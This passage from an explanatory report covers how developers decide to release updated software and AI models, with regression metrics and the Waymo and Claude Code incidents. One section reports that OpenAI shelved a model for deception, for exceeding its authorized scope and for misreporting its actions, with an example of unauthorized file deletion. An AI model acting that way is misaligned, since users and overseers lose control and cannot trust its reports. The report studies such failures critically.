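An engineering manager in Belgium compared results with requirements the company had set before testing. A system analyst in Sweden and a chief engineer in China relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. The analyst and a senior engineer in Britain also looked at whether the car kept behaving as expected as the miles accumulated. The senior engineer's company released software in phases, with a mileage target for each. These targets give a clear stopping point, but steady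 behavior over the available miles is weak evidence about very rare crashes, as the zero-failure calculation shows.

According to the managing director of a small Japanese company, certification tests use predefined scenarios and set a minimum standard, while statistics on human driving are a more demanding reference for cars in service. A car that passes every certification scenario can still drive worse than people do.

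Pressure to release could affect testing even when no manager overruled a failed test. Two interviewees in China said that limited time and resources affected how much testing their teams did. Tight schedules could also lead teams to accept known limitations. A candidate that undergoes fewer tests has fewer chances to fail, so the final report may show only passes.

None of the interviewees had a generally effective way to define "safe enough." The Swedish analyst used structured safety arguments, which break a broad claim such as "this car is safe" into smaller claims that tests can support. The broad claim still involved ethical, legal and organizational judgment. The researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts, so the study is better evidence of how such decisions can work than of how common each practice is.

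### OpenAI's rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Astra failed at this stage. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model's cancellation on September 28, shortly before its planned October launch. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception.

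Kanchwala writes in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model was expected to power ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other of how it reported its actions. These faults make each other worse. If an agent deletes files without permission but reports it accurately, the user can at least try to restore them, whereas if the report is false, the user may not find out until they need the files.

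Jain's explanation combines a "bar", which suggests a fixed requirement, with a comparison to the predecessor, which checks for regressions. A developer has good reason to use both, since a candidate could pass a lenient fixed test while being much less honest than its predecessor.

OpenAI had also tightened its alignment thresholds during the year, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alignment here means that a model does what its developer and users intend. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have failed a standard that an earlier model would not have faced. Tightening the thresholds after an incident and before the next decision is sound, because the change does not depend on how a particular candidate scored.

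Astra's capability does not seem to have made up for its behavior. Ray notes that OpenAI had described the model as state of the art in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and science, so an average of all its test results might well have favored release. Rejecting it over two kinds of behavior meant giving the results for those behaviors more weight than the rest, which Tuan and Sanyal's overall pass rate cannot do.

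OpenAI's formal process appears to be less developed than Waymo's. On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star." OpenAI is cautious because, in its view, each new level of AI capability brings complex behavior that is hard to foresee, so a safety case for a model is difficult to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

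A company that decides not to release a model to the public must still decide whether employees may use it. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and close monitoring. These precautions matter most for coding agents, because an agent that exceeds its instructions could damage the company's systems before any customer has access to it.

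### Medical devices: approving a plan for future updates

For some products, the law limits the developer's freedom to decide on a release. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its model every few months would have to apply repeatedly.

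Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, recommends three parts:

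1. **A description of the modifications.** This lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner.
2. **A modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. It includes the test methods and the acceptance criteria.
3. **An impact assessment.** This compares the modified device with the original, and weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

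The last requirement addresses a problem that affected GPT-4o, whose changes had looked beneficial one at a time.

Suppose a company sells software that detects blocked kidneys in ultrasound images. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for new scanners and release the update without another FDA review, but only if the updated model detects at least 90% of blockages in a fresh set of images and raises no more false alarms than before. If the company wants the software to detect tumors as well, it has to apply again, because the plan does not cover a new intended use.

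This is a fixed-threshold system in which the FDA examines the thresholds in advance. It prevents a company from relaxing its standards on the day of release, but the FDA has to judge the tests before anyone knows what the retrained model will get wrong.

### Vehicles: controlling the update process

United Nations Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it, including those in the European Union. It requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

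Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to:

- identify which vehicles will receive it and confirm that it is compatible with their hardware and software;
- assess whether it affects any system that an authority has approved, or any other system needed for safe driving;
- record whether it adds or changes functions;
- confirm that it has passed the manufacturer's verification and validation procedures.

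If the update affects the basis on which an authority approved the vehicle, the manufacturer has to go back to that authority. For wireless updates, the manufacturer also has to show that the vehicle has enough power to finish the installation and can restore the previous version or enter a safe state if the installation fails.

That last safeguard protects against a failed installation, but not against an update that installs correctly and makes the vehicle drive worse. Regulation 156 sets no minimum score for driving and leaves that to separate regulations for particular systems, such as automated lane keeping. A manufacturer could satisfy Regulation 156's update procedures with weak driving tests if those other regulations did not require better ones.

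The United States does not apply Regulation 156. Manufacturers there certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and federal regulators intervene mainly after a problem appears, as with the recall over Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses.

### The EU AI Act: deciding what counts as a new system

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest testing rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before then, to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, and the first will apply from December 2027.

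An update needs a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification." Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial. As with the FDA's plans, describing updates in advance reduces what the provider must do when it makes them.

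The definition is hard to apply to retraining. Suppose the provider of the hiring software retrains it on newer applications, and the model becomes less accurate for applicants over 50. Whether this affects compliance depends on how much accuracy the model has lost, which the provider can find out only by testing. The provider therefore has to run much of the assessment before it knows whether the law requires one.

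For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside examiner. Authorities can later inspect the documentation and act against a system that does not comply.

General-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT come under different rules. Providers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and reduce any serious risks they find. They do not need official approval for each new version, so the company decides whether to release an update.

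## Regression checks on individual cases

A candidate can be more accurate than the current version and still fail cases that the current version handles correctly. Suppose a company tests both versions of a customer-service model on the same 1,000 questions. The current version answers 800 correctly and the candidate 830:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current version right | 740 | 60 |
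| Current version wrong | 90 | 110 |

The score rose by 30 because the candidate fixed 90 cases and broke 60. Those 60 negative flips make up more than a third of the candidate's 170 errors. They are the errors customers are most likely to notice, because the same questions used to get correct answers.

### Counting negative flips

Researchers calculate the negative flip rate as a share of either all cases (60 / 1,000, or 6%) or only the cases the old version had right (60 / 800, or 7.5%). *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the measure for image classifiers, divides by all cases. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) and *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) do the same for language models. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version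 Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divide by only the cases the old version had right.

The difference is largest when the old version was weak. Phi 1, a small language model that Echterhoff and colleagues tested, solved only 3.4% of a set of school math problems. After an update to Phi 1.5, the negative flip rate was only 2% of all problems, but the new version failed 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

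Yan and colleagues also compare the number of flips with the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In the customer-service example, the candidate is wrong 17% of the time, so it would be expected to fail about 136 of the 800 cases the old version got right. It failed 60 of them, or 44% of the expected number. This ratio makes it easier to compare updates whose versions differ in accuracy.

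### McNemar's test and what it leaves out

McNemar's test checks whether the fixed cases outnumber the broken ones by more than chance would explain. It ignores the 850 cases in which both versions were right or both were wrong:

z = (fixed − broken) / √(fixed + broken) = (90 − 60) / √150 ≈ 2.4

Two equally accurate versions would differ by at least this much about 1.4% of the time, so the improvement is statistically significant. If the company had treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, z would have been 1.7, which is not significant.

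But the test is a poor measure of how disruptive the update is. An update that fixes 35 cases and breaks 5 also raises the score by 30 (z = 4.7), and so does one that fixes 315 and breaks 285 (z = 1.2). If an update fixes 60 cases and breaks 60, z is zero, even though the model now fails 60 cases it used to pass. The test also counts every case equally, as a pass rate does. A margin on the overall error rate has the same weakness, so a developer needs a separate limit on flips and has to read the broken cases.

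The flips may also be concentrated in one group of users. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions were in Spanish:

| Language | Questions | Current version right | Candidate right | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 100 | 80 | 62 | 7 | 25 |
| Other | 900 | 720 | 768 | 83 | 35 |

For Spanish speakers, accuracy fell from 80% to 62%, a statistically significant drop (z = −3.2). The company would have released the update to them because of the statistically significant improvement overall.

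Testers call such a group of cases a slice. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) compared two Claude models on 500 software issues. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the old model, resolved 71.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 76.8%, but Opus did worse in 7 of 52 slices. This finding calls for some caution because the slices held only 5 to 16 issues each, and the researchers had formed them so that Sonnet resolved nearly all or nearly none of the issues in each one. A slice with a perfect score could not improve, and one unlucky attempt was enough to count it as a regression.

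### How often real updates break things

Echterhoff and colleagues studied updates that are now several generations old. They adapted Meta's language models Llama 1 and Llama 2 to a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy rose only from 72.7% with Llama 1 to 72.9% with Llama 2, but 10.3% of all cases went from right to wrong. On a summarization task, 49% of summaries scored lower after the update, counting even the smallest drops, while the average score rose slightly. Most of those drops may have been too small for a reader to notice, so a developer who grades on a continuous scale should decide how large a drop matters.

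Sheng and Lu, in a study from August 2026, tested five updates within the same model families: two of Qwen and one each of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. All were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The flip rates here are shares of the old version's successes:

| Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
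| GPQA (multiple choice) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K (school math) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH (harder math) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

The worst case was an update of Mistral that gained 1.8 points on MATH but failed 248 of the 449 analyzed problems that the old version had solved. Some of the high regression rates probably reflect lucky guesses. The old models scored only slightly above chance on GPQA, and a new version can miss a question that the old one guessed correctly without being any less capable.

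Search systems have the same problem. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, a standard keyword-search method, with three neural ones. Each replacement found relevant passages for more questions overall. But when only the top result counted, they failed on 8.6% to 37.5% of the questions that BM25 had gotten right.

The definition of success also affects the flip rate. On HotpotQA, where questions require several passages, the replacements lost about 2% of BM25's successes when success meant finding one relevant passage in the top ten, but 12% to 17% when it meant finding every relevant passage. A developer whose product needs all the passages would badly underestimate the losses by relying on the first figure.

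### Looking for warning signs

If a developer could tell which answers were likely to be negative flips, staff could check those answers before anyone relied on them. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new version's confidence and the difference between the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer. They scored each signal by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

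No signal worked for all tasks and updates. The new version's confidence was best on multiple-choice questions, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, but it was worse than guessing (0.42) for one update on HumanEval. Comparing the versions' probabilities helped more often on programming and harder math, though not for every update. Combining several such comparisons rarely improved on the best single comparison.

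These figures also assume that someone already knows the old version was right. Without that knowledge, the AUROC of confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new version also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong. In live service nobody has the correct answers in advance, so the lower figures apply.

### Telling a regression from random variation

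Language models often choose their words partly at random, so some answers would flip between right and wrong even without an update. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an AI agent may give a different answer, use different tools or reason differently each time it repeats a test. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, there is a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that one run will be right and the next wrong. With 1,000 such questions, two runs of the same model would show about 160 negative flips (right, then wrong) and about 160 in the other direction.

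A developer can measure this background by running the current version twice and comparing the results. If that produces 45 negative flips and the candidate produces 60, the update may account for only about 15 of the 60.

Retraining can also change a model's answers to individual cases. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different labels to 10.4% of the images. Xie and colleagues found that retraining a language model with a different random seed turned right answers into wrong ones in 4.3% of cases, on average, across seven tasks. Repeating the test does not remove these errors, because the retrained model may give the wrong answer every time. They are real regressions for users, even if nothing in the update was meant to cause them.

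As with driving simulators, repeated runs help to separate lasting changes from chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapts the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. For each question,

index = (new share correct − old share correct) / S

where S is the typical size of the random error in that difference. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

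Cacioli asked small Llama and Qwen models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, ten times each. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, S was 0.085, so a question had to change by at least two answers in ten to count as reliably better or worse. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. Llama got worse at physics, and Qwen got worse at law.

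A comparison of single runs for Llama missed 42% of the changes that the index counted as reliable. A quarter of the changes the comparison flagged were noise by the same standard.

But the index uses the same S for every question, and random variation is much larger for questions that a model gets right about half the time. If both versions have a 50% chance on a question, their scores will differ by two or more answers in ten about half the time, and the index will wrongly flag a reliable change. A difference of five or more would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Half the Llama questions that the index flagged had changed by at least that much, so there was substantial change in both directions. The percentages are probably too high, though. For Qwen, the number of declines was also within the range that Cacioli got by shuffling the version labels at random.

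Calculating the random error separately for each question is safer. Rerunning only the cases that flipped requires the least computation. In the customer-service example, ten new runs of both versions on the 60 broken cases would take 1,200 runs, compared with 20,000 for all 1,000 questions. The original run should not count, because the developer chose these cases for their bad result. This method removes false alarms but cannot find regressions that the first run missed.

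*AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression in an agent as a statistically significant decline in quality. This rule is sensible for common faults, but a rare and serious failure may never occur often enough to reach significance. If the candidate reveals a customer's password once, the developer should investigate that run without waiting for another leak.

### Building and maintaining a regression suite

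A regression suite is a set of cases that the developer tests every candidate on. It can start with past incidents, such as the regressions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each incident, the developer saves the input, the surrounding data and a description of what went wrong. A few variations on the case help show whether the developer fixed the underlying fault or only that one example.

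Xie and colleagues suggest that a suite can also consist of critical use cases. A bank's suite might include sanctions checks, and a medical chatbot's might include heart attack symptoms. One new failure on such a case should block the release, however many other cases have improved. Passing once is weak evidence, though. By the rule of three, even 30 correct answers in a row to the same question show only that the model fails less than about 10% of the time.

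The suite also needs enough cases from each important group of users to detect a decline in that group. In the Spanish example, 100 questions were enough to detect an 18-point drop, but ten would not have been. Random sampling from live traffic will leave small groups with too few cases, so the developer has to collect extra cases from those groups.

Most tests of a language model can't require it to repeat an earlier answer word for word. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* instead looks for specific kinds of deterioration, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of sensitive data or greater bias. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends checking relationships that should hold in every run. For example, a customer's refund should not change because the customer said "good morning" first.

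Ordinary cases become less useful over time. In Cacioli's study, over half the questions could not reveal a change because the models always got them right or always got them wrong. The developer can replace such cases with recent ones from live use, then run both versions on the new cases to keep the comparison fair. Critical cases and past incidents should stay even if every version passes them, because they are there to catch a fault that returns.

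The developer also has to keep the suite out of the training data. If the developer fixes a failure by training the next version on it, the model may learn the answer to that case without learning to handle similar ones. The developer can instead train on some examples of each incident and test on others, preferably from different users. When Xie and colleagues tried to reduce flips, they likewise trained on one set of cases and reported results on another. Restricting access to the test cases also helps, because engineers who can read them may unintentionally tune the model to pass them.

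### Choosing tests when time is short

A large suite can take days to run. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, studied this problem with 224 simulated driving tests that took about 59 hours in total. The tests covered seven vehicles, 22 driving scenarios and two functions, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

The CRISP method uses the margin by which the old version passed each test to help decide which tests to run first. One requirement was to stay at least 20 meters behind the car ahead. A test in which the gap shrank to 25 meters has a margin of 5 meters, and one in which it never fell below 50 meters has a margin of 30. CRISP runs the first test earlier because a small deterioration in the new version would make it fail.

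The researchers created five faulty updates, including one that limited the cruise control to 10% of its braking force. CRISP found the first failure after an average of 3 tests, compared with 5.3 in random order. A rival method that looks for sudden jumps in the car's signals needed only 1.6 tests, but CRISP was better on average at finding all the failures early. CRISP did much worse than random order on an update that changed the following distance itself, taking 9 tests to find the first failure instead of 2.8.

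CRISP can also skip tests. If the seven vehicles had similar margins in a scenario, it runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and applies that result to the others. With the loosest definition of "similar," this saved about 4 of the 15 hours needed for a cruise-control update (26%) and about 3 of the 9.5 hours for a lane-keeping update (30%). These savings are surprisingly small, given that this setting ran only one vehicle per scenario. It missed 0% to 68% of failures, depending on the update. For the cruise-control updates, a stricter definition saved time without missing any failures.

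A developer can't know in advance which of these results to expect. The margins describe the old version, so they are useful only if the same cases remain difficult or easy after retraining, and they may not. Reordering the tests is much less risky than skipping some, because the developer can stop at the first serious failure and still run every test before approving a candidate.

For language models, Muse and colleagues run a few cases from each slice, compare the new model's behavior with the old one's, and test the most suspicious slices first. They found regressed slices earlier this way than by testing in random order. The critical cases should run every time, whatever the method predicts.

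### Training for compatibility

Developers can also train the new version to preserve the old one's successes. The usual method is distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs. Plain distillation would copy the old version's mistakes too, so Yan and colleagues developed focal distillation, which puts extra weight on cases the old version got right:

training loss = ordinary loss + Σ (α + β × R) × D

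For each training case, R is 1 if the old version was right and 0 otherwise, and D is the distance between the old and new versions' outputs. The constant α sets how strongly the new version must imitate the old one in general, and β sets how strongly it must do so on cases the old version got right.

In one experiment with image classifiers, training the new model to imitate the old one reduced the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4% of all cases, while the error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%. The two models had the same design and almost the same accuracy, so the experiment does not show what happens when imitation conflicts with a large improvement. Averaging the outputs of several models reduced negative flips further, to 1.7%, but the combined model had about 16 times as many parameters and would be too expensive for most large services.

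*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a way to train image classifiers that tries to preserve the margin by which the correct answer outscores the alternatives. When that margin is small, a slight change in the model can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues trained a small add-on called a compatibility adapter. It is trained on the old version's output wherever the adapted model predicts the wrong next word or part of a word, and on the new version's output everywhere else. In the Llama update described earlier, the adapter cut the flip rate from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. It worked badly when the old version's output was of little use for training. In the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, accuracy on school math fell from 30% to 27%, and flips fell by only 2%. The researchers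 warn that the new model could also pick up the old one's biases, a risk they did not test.

*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to training on human preferences, which can make a model refuse harmless questions it used to answer. The method pulls the new model toward the old one only where the new one seems to be doing worse. In one test on summaries, it reduced the share that GPT-4 Turbo judged worse than the old model's from 48% to 23%. In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, it reduced the share judged worse from 32% to 28%, but also the share judged better from 50% to 44%. Compatibility training can therefore remove some of the improvement that justified the update.

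### Sending cases back to the old version

Another option is to keep both versions in service and send the riskiest cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this in three experiments, sending back the 10% of cases that looked most likely to be negative flips. This caught 27% to 31% of the flips. But the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one had right, and accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain came from a test of 164 programming problems, so it represents about three problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals used to predict flips after seeing the results.

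The company must pay to keep the old version running and secure. Signals that compare the versions add to the cost, because both versions have to process every request before the system can choose an answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) avoids running a second answering model by letting the system decline to answer. The paper sets the threshold for declining on separate test data, to limit how many correct answers the system loses.

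A search system can combine the two versions' results. In one of Irankhah and Arif's tests, a neural method failed on 97 questions that BM25 had handled. Mixing the two rankings reduced these flips to 23, but the net gain over BM25 fell from 1,177 questions to 873. On HotpotQA, alternating between the two lists reduced flips and also increased the net gain. Keeping all the results from both lists prevents these flips entirely, but it can double the text the language model has to process.

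Routing is easier when a whole slice has got worse, because the developer doesn't have to predict individual flips. In the customer-service example, the company could send Spanish questions to the old version and everything else to the candidate. On the test set, that would give 80 + 768 = 848 correct answers, compared with 830 for the candidate alone. The company should first confirm the difference on new Spanish questions, since a slice that stands out in one test may have done badly partly by chance.

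## Degradation found after release

Some faults get past every test. The tests may not include the situation that causes the fault, or the fault may come from a change that nobody treated as a new version, such as an edit to a chatbot's instructions. The best evidence comes from incidents that a company had to report to a regulator or chose to publish. Faults that nobody noticed leave no such record, so the typical delay in finding a fault may be longer than in these cases.

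### Waymo's school-bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the fall of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software already had a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle, and the feature then moved the car on.

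| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it. Waymo's field monitoring picks up the event, which engineers later identify as the first known case |
| September 25 | First of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
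| October 30 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5 to 17 | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected cars in stages |
| November 14 | Last of the 12 citations |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report |

Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knows of no collisions caused by the fault.

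A test of the new predictions alone would probably have missed the problem, because they could have been more accurate on average and still triggered the old feature at the wrong moment. A collision test would have missed it too, because the cars hit nobody. A closed-loop scenario with a stopped school bus could have exposed the fault, but only if it continued after the car stopped and required the car to wait until the stop arm retracted. Both versions would have passed a scenario that ended when the car stopped.

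Replaying old recordings of school-bus stops might also have revealed the problem, because the candidate would have planned to move where the current version remained stopped. But a developer who samples recent driving in August will find few such stops, since most schools are closed in July. The recall report does not list the tests that Waymo ran on the release.

Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that if the school bus failures were new that fall, the earlier miles were driven on different software and clearly did not predict how the system would behave around school buses.

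### Why the violations continued

The fix did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by November 20, about three months into the school year. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by December 1. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district's count was 24 by mid-January, an increase of five in eight weeks that included the winter holiday. The fix may have helped, but the numbers are small and the amount of driving may have changed.

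At least one of the later violations had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin on January 12. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," although the bus had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody crashed.

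The fault from the August release caused the software to move the car on without being told to, whereas in January the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer. The January violation is therefore not evidence that Waymo failed to fix the August fault, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The two faults also need different tests. If the simulated remote worker always answers correctly, the software will pass no matter how often real workers make mistakes. The developer could show real workers recorded scenes, with the same camera views and time pressure as in live service, and count the wrong answers. It could then simulate what the car does after a wrong answer. For example, the software might keep waiting if the car's own sensors detect an extended stop arm. Less than six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo, in *Information Request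 ID PE25013-1* (2025), to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses.

Visibility may have caused another violation. NHTSA opened its investigation after a news report about a Waymo car that drove around a school bus in Atlanta on September 22. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. A test that gives the planner the exact state of the bus would not reveal that problem. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onward, but some may be unrelated to the August release because the count began before it.

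In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished deploying the fix. This is serious, but it does not show that the fix had no effect, because the period after the fix may have been longer, with more driving and more people watching for violations. NHTSA has not yet determined the causes.

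Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness. Koopman points out that the Austin cases came to light mainly because the district's buses have cameras, while those in Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a violation.

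Confirming that a fix has worked can take much longer than deploying it. The 12 citations linked to the August fault came about once every four days. It would take about four months without a citation to show with 95% confidence that a fix had cut that rate by at least 90%. This estimate uses the rule of three and assumes the same amount of driving and enforcement. Waymo filed its recall report 23 days after the rollout ended.

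### Claude Code: three changes outside the model

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consists of a model and a program that gives the model instructions, manages the conversation and controls settings. In March and April 2026, users complained that the agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model.

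On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the high setting sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays for most tasks, and Anthropic thought users would accept the decline in exchange for speed. Many did not, and Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff." The company had misjudged what its users wanted, which more test questions could not have revealed. A trial that let some users choose between the settings might have helped.

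On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back, to make resuming the session cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive.

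Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the bug. It occurred only in sessions that a user had left and later resumed. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

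On April 16, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with an added instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

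A drop of that size is easy to miss even with the right kind of test. If accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, a comparison with 500 separate tasks per version has less than a one-in-five chance of finding a significant difference. A 90% chance requires about 5,000 tasks per version. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to these instructions. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it will also add a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

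### Faults in serving the model

The computers that run a model can also degrade its answers. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip, and its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that unintentionally degraded the models' answers in August and September 2025.

In the first of these incidents, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer inputs. Starting on August 5, this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had bad results repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

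On August 25, a configuration error began giving high probabilities to words or characters that should almost never have appeared. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

Another fault affected how the system chose each token, which is a word or part of a word. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the system then picks at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token, because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they rewrote the code to eliminate the cause. This exposed another bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned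 completely wrong results. The errors depended on how many requests the chips processed together and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The table covers all six faults. The tests in the last column are possibilities suggested by how each fault worked.

| Fault | Start to fix or reversal | Test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 34 days | A trial of whether users prefer speed or quality |
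| Reasoning deleted after a break | 15 days | Resuming an idle session and continuing for several turns |
| Word limits | 4 days | Broader coding tests, with and without each instruction |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days until the first deployment of the fix | Test questions sent through the live routing system |
| Stray characters | 8 days | An automatic check for unexpected languages and syntax errors |
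| Faulty choice of tokens | 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 | A comparison with an exact calculation, at many batch sizes |

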